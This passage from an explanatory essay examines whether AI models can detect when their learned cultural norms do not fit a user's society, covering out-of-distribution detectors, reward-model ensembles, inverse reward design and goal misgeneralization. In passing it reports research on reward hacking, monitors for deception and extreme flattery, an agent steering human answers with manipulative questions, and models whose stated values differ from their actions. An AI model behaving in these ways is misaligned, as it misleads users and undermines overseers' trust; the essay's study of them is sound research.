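At 97% the case counts as familiar, and at 55% it counts as unfamiliar.

Other detectors measure distance among the network's internal features, such as the hidden state after a prompt. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

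distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each feature's difference from the average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A difference of 5 adds 1 to the total if the standard deviation is 5, and 100 if it is 0.5. When the training data have labelled classes, the detector calculates the distance to each class's average and uses the smallest.

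Density models estimate how probable the input itself is. A language model does this anyway whenever it predicts the next token, and the standard summary for a text of T tokens is its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(token_t | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and its score measures how much their answers differ. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree where the data are consistent with several answers.

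### The same text gets the same score

Suppose 90% of people in one society and 30% in another think it acceptable to point out a mistake while a manager is presenting. An employee in each society asks a chatbot about it in the same words, without naming the country. Like a probe, these detectors work only from the text, so both questions get the same score, and the detector flags both or neither at any threshold. If it flags neither, the second employee gets advice that 70% of the people around them would reject.

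Collecting more messages doesn't help. As *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains, if the inputs keep the same distribution, so does every statistic calculated from them, however much the right answers change. The same limit applies to detectors designed to react to harm rather than novelty. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for networks that predict one column of a table from labelled example rows. The detector briefly retrains part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying right on familiar rows. This is easier when the batch is unlike those rows. If only the right answers have changed, the batch still resembles the familiar rows, so the detector should raise no more alarms than it would without the change.

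A few answers from people in the second society would reveal the change of norms, which no amount of text can do. If 30% of the society's people accept the correction, there is an 85% chance that at most four of ten randomly chosen residents will accept it. If 90% accepted it, that chance would be about 1 in 7,000.

Low confidence could still mark some questions as contentious, but it can't distinguish a norm that differs between societies from one that people dispute everywhere. A model that fits its training data perfectly outputs the average approval across societies. If nine in ten of the judgments came from the first society, that average is 84%, the same as for a norm that 84% of people accept in both societies.

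### An unfamiliar society may have the same norm

A detector can score the two cases differently if a place name, the language or the location of the user's phone distinguishes them. But the score depends on how rare such prompts were in training, while a flag should depend on whether the norm the model would apply holds where the user is.

| | The model's norm holds there | The model's norm does not hold there |
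| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar society, low score | **No flag, correctly.** An employee in Utrecht asks about correcting a manager. | **Miss.** An employee in Tokyo asks for advice, and the model applies an outdated picture of Japanese offices. |
| Unfamiliar society, high score | **False alarm.** A user in Laos asks whether a candidate may play phone games during a job interview. | **Correct flag.** A user in Laos asks about correcting a manager, and people there expect juniors to wait. |

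The Tokyo case is plausible, since three models' advice to Japanese users seemed to follow an old stereotype, even though Japan is a common topic. The Lao cases are invented, but they show the difficulty, because a detector that responds to the word "Laos" will flag both.

How much this matters depends on where the errors are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions come from familiar societies, where the model's norm fails 20% of the time, and 100 come from unfamiliar ones, where it fails 40% of the time. A detector that recognizes unfamiliar societies perfectly will flag those 100 questions and catch 40 of the 220 failures. Its flags are right 40% of the time, compared with 22% for random flags, but it misses 82% of the failures, all of them in societies that the training data cover well. The detector would do even worse if failure rates differed less between the two groups. The difference may well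 be smaller, because the models in the everyday-norms study predicted what is distinctive about Western norms no better than what is distinctive about Asian ones.

### What uncertainty and distance measure

Even newness is hard to detect. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the two most popular kinds of score measure something other than newness. Output probability shows whether a model is unsure which of its labels applies, and feature distance shows whether an input produces unusual features. A network can learn to sort cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may confidently label it a truck.

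Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Even a classifier fitted to these networks' features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, couldn't fully separate the two on the harder sets. Using only the most informative features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image were poor for others, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

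Output probability was unreliable for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Networks had low confidence on familiar photographs that contained several objects and had several correct labels, and these were hard to distinguish from unfamiliar images (AUROC of about 0.6). Networks also had high confidence on many unfamiliar images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, output-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks.

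Both errors also occur with norms. When a society's members disagree about a behaviour, a model should be unsure about it even if it knows the society well. A model can also be sure that employees should speak up even if it has never learned how people in Vientiane would react.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in one text model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 96% of the time on its own dataset. It was so confident on two other datasets that the detectors accepted more than nine in ten of those examples as familiar. One of these datasets, SNLI, has the same task with different sentences, so the model's confidence there may have been justified. Even justified confidence is a problem for anyone who wants to use low confidence to detect unfamiliar text.

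### Remedies that did not work

Adding the two kinds of score helped on some image sets but not on others. Li and colleagues also trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a sample of outliers. It got better at detecting most kinds of new image, but its accuracy fell by more than 10 points on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The equivalent for norms would be a model that gives hesitant answers whenever a prompt mentions an unfamiliar place, even when its advice would have been good.

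Another remedy was to add a class for "anything else". A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, identified bottles and cans as new but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines. Detection improved slowly as networks got larger. Even the largest, trained on images from across the internet, had an error of more than 5% on a hard set because the features of some new images were indistinguishable from those of familiar ones.

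Density models have a different fault, which Li and colleagues illustrate with two bell curves. Familiar numbers are centred on 0 and new ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar numbers perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, which puts the centre of the familiar numbers far below zero, gives higher numbers higher anomaly scores and reaches 0.92. The best anomaly score therefore depends on what the new inputs look like, as well as on how probable an input is under the training data.

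Separating model ignorance from human disagreement may not be enough to detect a change of norms. Ignorance here means uncertainty about which version of the model the data support. It should be greatest far from the training data, but it shrinks as data accumulate, even if they all come from the same source. In an experiment with planes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that more training data made this uncertainty less useful for out-of-distribution detection. Another million Dutch and American judgments about correcting managers would likewise make a model more certain of its advice, including its advice in Bangkok.

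Most of these experiments used image classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Language models learn a far wider range of features, so some of the failures may be milder in text. However, a norm shift is harder to detect than anything in the experiments, because images of different classes, such as dogs and trucks, look different, while the same text can appear under different norms.

Li and colleagues also point out that detection can conflict with good design. Engineers want a network's predictions to stay the same when only the style of an input changes, so those predictions are a poor sign that the style has changed. The same may be true of languages. A developer wants a question about boiling eggs to get the same answer in Thai and in Dutch, but training for that consistency could also make the model respond less to the language, which is the only clue to where the user lives.

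### Can an ensemble of reward models do better?

During values training, many developers use a reward model, a network that learns from human preference judgments to score answers, and adjust the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Reward models are a natural place to look for uncertainty about norms, because they contain much of what the chatbot will learn about acceptable behaviour. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to estimate their uncertainty is to train several and measure how much their scores vary. In the simplest version, the models differ only in the random numbers used in training.

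Disagreement between reward models reveals some bad answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained two reward models on preferences from a larger one, whose scores it treated as the true quality. The gap between the two models' scores had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−.05), but a correlation of −.70 on answers that another model had produced specifically to exploit one of them. The stronger correlation results partly from how those answers were produced, because the attacking model was rewarded for finding answers that one reward model scored high and the other scored low. Advice that suits the wrong country is usually fluent and polite, so it probably resembles the ordinary answers, on which disagreement provided almost no information about quality.

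Mistakes that all the members share cause a more basic problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all J members share and a part u that is its own. If the parts are independent,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = (J − 1) / J × Var(u)

Error that reward models share does not affect how much they disagree. If four reward models have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.04, their expected disagreement is only 0.03, but the error of their average has a variance of 1.01. Four others with no shared error and an individual error variance of 1 have an expected disagreement of 0.75, and the error of their average has a variance of 0.25. The second group's average is far more accurate, even though its models disagree 25 times as much.

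Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' own scores can reveal an error they all share. Suppose three reward models all give "speak up now" a score of +1. They could all be right, or the advice could deserve −1 in Bangkok, which would make all three scores 2 points too high. Only outside evidence, such as ratings from people in Thailand, can distinguish the two cases, because the scores are the same in both.

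### How much error do models share?

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models made chatbots less likely to exploit flaws in the reward models but did not eliminate the problem, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members share a bias, a larger ensemble brings the chatbot closer to what that bias favours.

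One such bias works directly against flags. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on factual and mathematical questions. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer carried this caveat, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Because all five share this bias, an ensemble of them could penalize a chatbot for expressing doubt without any disagreement between their scores.

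The standard formula for the number of independent opinions that a panel of n models is worth, given an average error correlation of ρ, is

n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines nine language models that labelled the same texts. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models choose the same wrong answers more often on multiple-choice exams.

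### The .97 correlation in descriptions of culture

*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey that asked people in nine countries, including France, India, Japan and Mexico, which artifacts, practices or other attributes they considered most important in their culture. A language model sorted the free-text answers into 11 facets, such as cuisine, architecture, religious rituals and values. For each country, the share of mentions that each facet received formed a profile of what people there emphasize.

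The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku about each country's culture, using 85 prompts five times each, and calculated the same kind of profile from the 425 answers. For GPT-4o and Claude, the match with the residents' profile was worse in countries culturally further from the United States. Gemini showed no clear trend. Subtracting the residents' profile from a model's gave 99 errors per model, one for each facet in each country. These errors correlated at .968 to .977 between any two models. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that switching from one leading model to another would hardly help.

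If errors about norms were this similar, three models would be equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × .97), or about 1.02, independent models. But the study measured which aspects of a culture the models mention, not their judgments of right and wrong. A model could say too little about French cooking and still describe accurately how French employees treat their managers.

The error calculation also inflates the correlation, because it subtracts the same residents' profile from each model's profile. The errors therefore tend to move together even if the models have little in common. In the residents' profile, architecture and physical spaces received 45% of mentions on average, and no other facet received more than about 14%. Suppose two models spread their mentions evenly over the 11 facets, except for unrelated deviations of about two percentage points. With average resident shares like these, the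 two models' errors would still correlate at about .97.

The method also makes the models' answers look more evenly spread across facets. A long answer earned one mark for every facet it mentioned, however briefly, while the survey answers were often only a few words long. The .97 therefore shows mainly that all three models gave a more balanced account than residents did. When errors were compared across countries within a single facet, the average correlation was .82, and for events it was only .35.

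There is also evidence that models share cultural gaps that does not depend on this calculation. Models from different companies lacked largely the same facts about Arab culture, and the four models in the everyday-norms study were poor at predicting the same behaviours. Neither result shows that shared errors about norms are close to .97. The models that answered World Values Survey questions about ethics disagreed with one another more than people did, so disagreement between models could provide some warning on such questions.

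Ensemble disagreement can be a more useful warning when the members are built on different base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual success and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when both kinds were trained on identical preference data, so the members of an ensemble built on one base model will share that model's leanings. An ensemble that mixes the two might flag some questions on which the individual and the group have competing claims, but it would still give the same sentence the same score whether the user was in Utrecht or Bangkok.

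### When the preferences come from somewhere else

Reward models lose accuracy when they predict preferences from an unfamiliar source, even on a similar subject. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen reward models on one dataset of preferences about helpful or harmless answers, with labels from a smaller model. They then tested the reward models on two other datasets of the same type, using the accuracy of same-size models trained on correct labels as a ceiling.

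With the standard training method, the reward models came within 1.0 percentage point of the ceiling on the dataset they were trained on, but fell 6.4 points short on the others. The smaller model's mistakes accounted for only about 1.2 points of that shortfall. Le and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the reward models' hidden states too much during this training. This reduced the shortfall on the other datasets to 5.5 points, and the models slightly exceeded the ceiling on the original one.

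The datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles and annotator instructions, so the study mixes input shift with changes in what people prefer. It also does not compare cultures. It does show that high accuracy on familiar preferences is poor evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

Training a reward model on preferences from the relevant culture helps more than making it larger. *CRISP* (2026) compares small reward models trained on culture-specific preferences with general ones, some of them much larger. Each model picked the best of several answers to questions about culturally appropriate behaviour, and the small models chose better on both benchmarks. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses a general reward model to select the preferences specific to one of seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Mexico, then trains a separate version of the model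 on them. This procedure can find differences in preference that an OOD detector can't, because the procedure starts with choices that people in each country have made.

### A cheap screen for unfamiliar text

Detectors can still flag some unfamiliar language and subject matter with little extra computation. Perplexity needs only the probabilities that a language model computes as it processes the prompt. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests how well several scores separate new kinds of text from the training text of Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The table gives the AUROC for three of these scores, including the paper's own method, which learns how to combine the features of a text's tokens.

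| Kind of text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Covid texts | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Clinical texts | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 4chan posts | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Reports | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

All three scores detect tweets almost perfectly, perhaps because tweets look unlike other writing. Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance perform close to chance on reports, and a question about office manners in ordinary English is probably more like a report than a tweet. A question in Lao would look unusual to a model trained on little Lao text. A warning would be useful in that case, because models make more mistakes in languages with little training text and their confidence is less informative.

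In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on a restricted set of chatbot conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of misconduct absent from that set, including deception about tool use and extreme flattery. At a low rate of false alarms, the classifier alone caught 39% of the bad conversations. Adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised this to 45%. None of the seven kinds concerns a local norm, but the result suggests that out-of-distribution detection can improve a system that already looks for known problems.

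The benchmark also contains 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, included to measure false alarms. Translation changes the language but not the advice or the standard for judging it, so this set stands in for an unfamiliar society with a familiar norm. The benchmark has no matching set in which advice that was acceptable in English becomes unacceptable to Swahili speakers.

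Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless inputs that were wrongly flagged to the training data, so that the detector stops treating them as unusual. This could remove a useful warning about unfamiliar norms. If annotators who have never lived in East Africa mark Swahili conversations as harmless, the detector will learn to treat Swahili as familiar. It will then flag fewer conversations with users there, even though the model has learned nothing about their norms.

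## How would an agent act if it trusted its values only where they were learned?

A developer can build doubt into the agent's objective instead of scoring how unusual an input is. The agent then relies on its values in conditions like those where it learned them and treats them as a guess elsewhere. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for simulated robots. Almost none of the results concern cultural norms, but the mathematics shows what a model would need to doubt a norm for the right reasons.

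### A reward function as evidence

A reward function scores outcomes, and an agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, so she rewards speed and penalizes grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

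They propose that the robot treat the function as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind. A function with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the missing penalty is no evidence that Alice doesn't mind lava. The probability of each candidate for what she really wanted is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature, such as grass or lava. Alice wrote the weights w̃ for the training environment M̃. φ̃ is the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in M̃, so w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were what Alice wanted. A higher β means Alice is better at writing reward functions. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) for every reward function she could have written, so w does not become more probable just by scoring all behaviour highly. If the training environment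 has no lava, the weight on lava affects only the prior P(w), and the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

The robot also has to act on its doubt. Maximizing the average reward over the candidates would waste it, because that is the same as using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case:

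route* = argmax_route min_w w·φ(route)

*Inverse Reward Design* tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements per square, and the reward came from examples of dirt, grass and target squares. Robots that used inverse reward design still avoided lava far better than robots that took the reward literally. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target. A language model that treats the meeting in Bangkok as an ordinary office meeting has the same problem, because it discards the unfamiliar details before they can raise any doubt.

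### Two values that agree in training

In this example with invented numbers, a model has learned workplace norms only from Dutch meetings. It scores advice on whether a mistake gets corrected on the spot and whether the manager loses face. One candidate value function gives these features weights of 1 and 0, so only the correction counts. The other gives them weights of 1 and −3, so loss of face lowers the score. In the Dutch meetings, nobody ever loses face over a correction.

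| Advice | Candour only (prior 75%) | Candour and face (prior 25%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utrecht: speak up now | 1 | 1 |
| Utrecht: wait | 0 | 0 |
| Bangkok: speak up now | 1 | −2 |
| Bangkok: wait | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the designers could have rewarded either speaking up or waiting, and rewarded speaking up. With β = 3, both candidates in the table give that choice a probability of e³ / (e³ + 1), or 95%, so the posterior stays at 75% and 25%. Another million judgments from Utrecht would not separate them. Training does count against a candidate that prefers waiting in Utrecht, because that candidate gives the designers' choice a probability of only 5%.

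In Bangkok, speaking up is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25 on average, and waiting is worth 0. An agent that maximizes the average tells the employee to speak up, but one that chooses the option with the best worst case compares −2 with 0 and recommends waiting.

The agent now asks a Thai colleague whether the employee should speak up. The colleague's answer fits the right candidate 90% of the time. If the colleague says to wait, the probability that face counts rises from 25% to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 75%. Speaking up is then worth −1.25 on average, so both agents recommend waiting.

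If the colleague in Bangkok says to speak up, the probability that face counts drops to 3.6%. The cautious agent's advice now depends on whether its sample includes the candidate in which face counts. With ten draws, the chance of including it falls from 94% before the question to 30% after it. A second colleague in Bangkok who gives the same answer lowers the chance to 4%. A million answers from Utrecht could not have produced these reductions.

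The cautious choice also depends on which option counts as neutral. The table gives waiting a score of 0 under both candidates. If speaking up were the zero point instead, waiting in Bangkok would score −1 under the first candidate and +2 under the second, and the agent, with the same doubts, would recommend speaking up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and got their best results by measuring rewards against the robot's average behaviour in training. In this example, that method favours waiting. A robot can usually stand still, but an adviser has no equivalent neutral option because an employee who stays silent lets the mistake go ahead.

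### The version that asks

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the agent choose its questions. The agent asks the designer to pick the best of a few reward functions, updates its beliefs, and asks again. Each time, it chooses the question whose answer should tell it most about the true reward. As in the split between model ignorance and human disagreement, it counts only the uncertainty about the answer that knowing the true reward would remove. Before asking the Thai colleague, the agent has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Even if it knew the true reward, 0.47 bits would remain because colleagues are sometimes mistaken, so the answer should give it 0.41 bits of information about the reward. The same question about Utrecht would give it none, because both candidates predict the same answer.

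In their example, an assistant books flights for Alice, who dislikes stopovers and overnight flights. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because in her tests the assistant already picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. Under the active method, she must choose between a reward function that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her choice shows how much she minds flying at night.

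In tests that used only simulated users, as few as five small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Questions chosen to be informative worked better than random ones.

The method can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, because Alice judges every reward function by the behaviour it produces there. A developer who asked Dutch raters better and better questions about Dutch meetings would still learn nothing about saving a Thai manager's face. The colleague's answer in the example is so useful because it is about the new setting.

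### When the parts of "respect" come apart

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, describes the same difficulty at the level of concepts in *Reward splintering for AI design*. He argues that most labels stand for a set of features that usually occur together. Happy people, for example, usually smile and say in surveys that they are happy. Value splintering happens when a reward depends on such a label and the label's features stop occurring together.

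"Respect" is a bundle of this kind. In the Dutch meetings, an employee who corrects the manager openly is honest, treats the manager as an equal and leaves the manager's standing intact. Raters who call this respectful could mean any of the three, but in Bangkok the employee may not be able to do all three at once.

Armstrong's proposal for detecting this is to collect several reward functions that fit the labelled data, preferring simple ones, and to measure how much it costs to serve a mixture of them rather than each alone. One way to write such a measure, with p_i for the weight of candidate i and R_i for its reward, is

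splintering = Σ_i p_i max_a R_i(a) − max_a Σ_i p_i R_i(a)

where a is the advice. In Utrecht both terms are 1, so splintering is zero. In Bangkok the first is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 and the second is 0.25, so splintering is 0.5. Decision theorists know this quantity as the expected value of perfect information. It is also the most reward the agent should give up to find out which candidate is right. This makes it a better trigger for a flag than unfamiliarity, because it stays at zero in a strange place where all the candidates recommend the same thing.

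Armstrong proposes that the agent act conservatively or ask people for more labels once the measure passes a threshold. But an agent that chooses its own questions could steer the answers. For example, "Would it be dishonest to stay silent?" and "Would speaking up embarrass your manager?" invite the same Thai colleague to give opposite answers about whether to speak up. Armstrong suggests training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but expects this to stop working once the agent can predict the effect of any question it asks.

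Ordinary, unlabelled text can show a model which features occur separately. Armstrong explains this in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, using images of one handwritten digit above another. If every labelled image shows either two 0s or two 1s, a classifier could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or a single curve in either. Unlabelled images of a 0 above a 1 reveal that the top and bottom digits are separate features. Similarly, emails from Thai offices could show a model that people there seldom combine respect with open correction. The model would learn from such text that its candidates conflict in Thailand, but not which one to follow.

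### Extending a concept

Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for carrying a concept past such a break. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction he co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because everything else about dying followed from it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, and people redefined death in terms of the brain. A police robot that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

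Some concepts have several natural extensions. Armstrong's example is temperature, which now means both a quantity in physics and how hot a person feels. In such cases he suggests mixing the extensions, with diminishing returns, so that none is sacrificed completely. In the Bangkok example, the employee might pass the manager a note during the meeting. If that is worth 0.6 under both candidates, it beats waiting, and it beats speaking up both on average and in the worst case. GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0 gave compromises of this sort when asked nearly the same question. Armstrong concedes that mixing fails when values are strictly opposed, and he calls it a placeholder for a better method.

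The theory is thin, and Armstrong says that how well human values extend is more a question for experiments. His examples also differ from the cultural case. When surgeons first restarted a heart, nobody had settled what to call it, but people in Bangkok already know what they consider respectful. A model that extends the Dutch concept by simplicity or analogy is guessing at something it could learn from them, so concept extrapolation seems better suited to situations that are new to everyone.

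### Why the failure looks fluent

A system that fails by getting stuck is easy to notice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse failure, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, alongside a partner that visited them in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it around obstacles just as skilfully, even though it could observe that it was losing reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

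The reward was correct. Throughout training, following the partner had meant visiting the spheres in the right order, just as being candid had meant being respectful in the Dutch meetings. If a model's Lao is poor, its awkward sentences will warn the user. But a model that writes excellent Thai while applying Dutch norms will produce a tactful, well-organized script for interrupting the manager, and nothing in the writing will give the employee a reason to doubt the advice.

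The definition of goal misgeneralization covers only part of the cultural problem. It requires that the system be able to pursue the intended goal after a small adjustment, such as a different prompt. The models that gave better advice once the prompt named the country meet this condition, so their defaulting to English-speaking countries looks like goal misgeneralization. A model that still gets a norm in Laos wrong after being told the country may not know the norm.

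A model can also misgeneralize a habit of asking questions. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before solving a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" A model trained to ask where the user lives could likewise ask before every answer.

### Which value does a language model pick?

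Several experiments have set up the two-candidate problem in language models, but none used cultural norms. In the simplest, from *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer in training was always option A, and the model learned to favour that position.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The preferences fit a taste for either affordable or American things. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Training on such documents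 can therefore determine which of two values a model learns from identical examples. If the same holds for norms, the balance of societies in the pretraining text may determine what a model learns "respectful" to mean, before raters compare any of its answers.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that this effect is fragile. Its models assigned ships to trade routes, either to follow a charter of rules or to make a profit. GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, was trained first on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives gave the same answer. When the motives later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the two versions still endorsed the charter about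 equally.

The setting is artificial, but two of these results matter for culture. A few judgments from cases where candidate values disagree may outweigh a great deal of general instruction, which is encouraging for anyone who can collect them in Bangkok. Also, a model that sincerely says it respects local customs may act on something else, so what it says about its values is poor evidence of what it will advise.

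Written principles without examples also had a limited effect. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the final training examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had read unrelated documents. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. A model may need demonstrations from many places before it reliably applies a principle that tells it to follow local norms.

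### Do the conditions hold for a language model?

Alice's robot can doubt its reward because it knows what the training maps contained. A developer could keep a similar record for preference data by noting where each rater lives and which society each question concerns. No such record exists for most pretraining text, which does include Thailand, so the model has read about the country without any values training there. If it distrusted every norm from outside its raters' countries, it would discard real knowledge, but if it trusted everything it had read, it would keep its stereotype of Japan. Calculating Z(w) is also a problem because it requires the behaviour that each possible reward function would have produced, and a language model would need a separate training run for each one.

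Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, avoid those training runs and come closest to applying the idea to a language model. They compare the outputs of a model trained to be less toxic with those of the original, and infer a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the difference. They then separate the uncertainty due to noisy preferences from the uncertainty about the reward itself, and use the second to flag unfamiliar prompts. They tested the method on toxicity and helpfulness. However, their reward depends only on the text of the answer. "Correct him now" would get the same score and uncertainty in Utrecht and Bangkok, so none of the candidate rewards can fit both cities. Including the prompt in the features would remove this obstacle.

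Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method fails if the candidates don't include a good approximation of the true reward. In the worked example, an agent that had never considered face would be certain that only candour counts. It would see no reason to ask, and if a colleague told it to wait, it would assume that this was one of the 10% of answers that are mistaken. A language model has an advantage here because it can write its own candidates in words. But the models in the everyday-norms study estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size, so their candidates would probably be too similar to one another.

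The candidates must also describe the right people's wishes. Inverse reward design infers what the designer wanted. If Dutch raters want candour everywhere, an agent that infers this perfectly will be candid in Bangkok too. The agent's doubt is useful only if the designers wanted advice that suits the user's own society.

An agent could find the missing candidates by observing how people in a society behave. Oliveira et al. (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, inferred rewards from how people played an online cooking game, and found that Latino participants gave more weight to altruistic behaviour than White participants did. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents update their beliefs about a group's norms after every action they see, assuming that everyone else knows the norms and plans around them. A chatbot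 rarely sees anyone act, but it could use a few stated judgments instead. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that, while in use, infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations. Answers from Thai employees could serve as those demonstrations.

Caution also rules out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The problem grows with the number of candidate norms. If 20 candidates each ruled out a random 5% of ordinary answers, an agent that respected all of them would reject 64%. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring every candidate to agree may be too conservative, and that averaging depends heavily on the prior. In the worked example, the averaging agent recommends speaking up as long as it gives the face candidate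 a probability below one third, but the training data doesn't determine that probability.

A less demanding kind of caution could make cultural errors worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when choosing among several answers from a language model, by lowering the estimated reward of answers that look unlike the training data. The paper tests this on reasoning tasks and predicts that it will carry over to alignment. But with cultural norms, the familiar answer is often the risky one. "Speak up now" is common in Dutch and American advice, while a suggestion to raise the error later, as a request for the manager's guidance, is probably rarer. The penalty would therefore push the model back towards its default.

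## Does training on some cultures carry over to cultures left out?

Training a model on Thai judgments could teach it something about Thailand, while making it more cautious doesn't. But developers will never have good data for every society, so it matters whether training on some societies helps with the rest.

### Testing on countries the model never saw

Researchers can test this by training a model on some countries, leaving others out of the training data entirely, and testing it on both groups. If the model does better on the left-out countries than it did before training, the training carried over. The gap between its results on the two groups shows how much of the improvement did not carry over.

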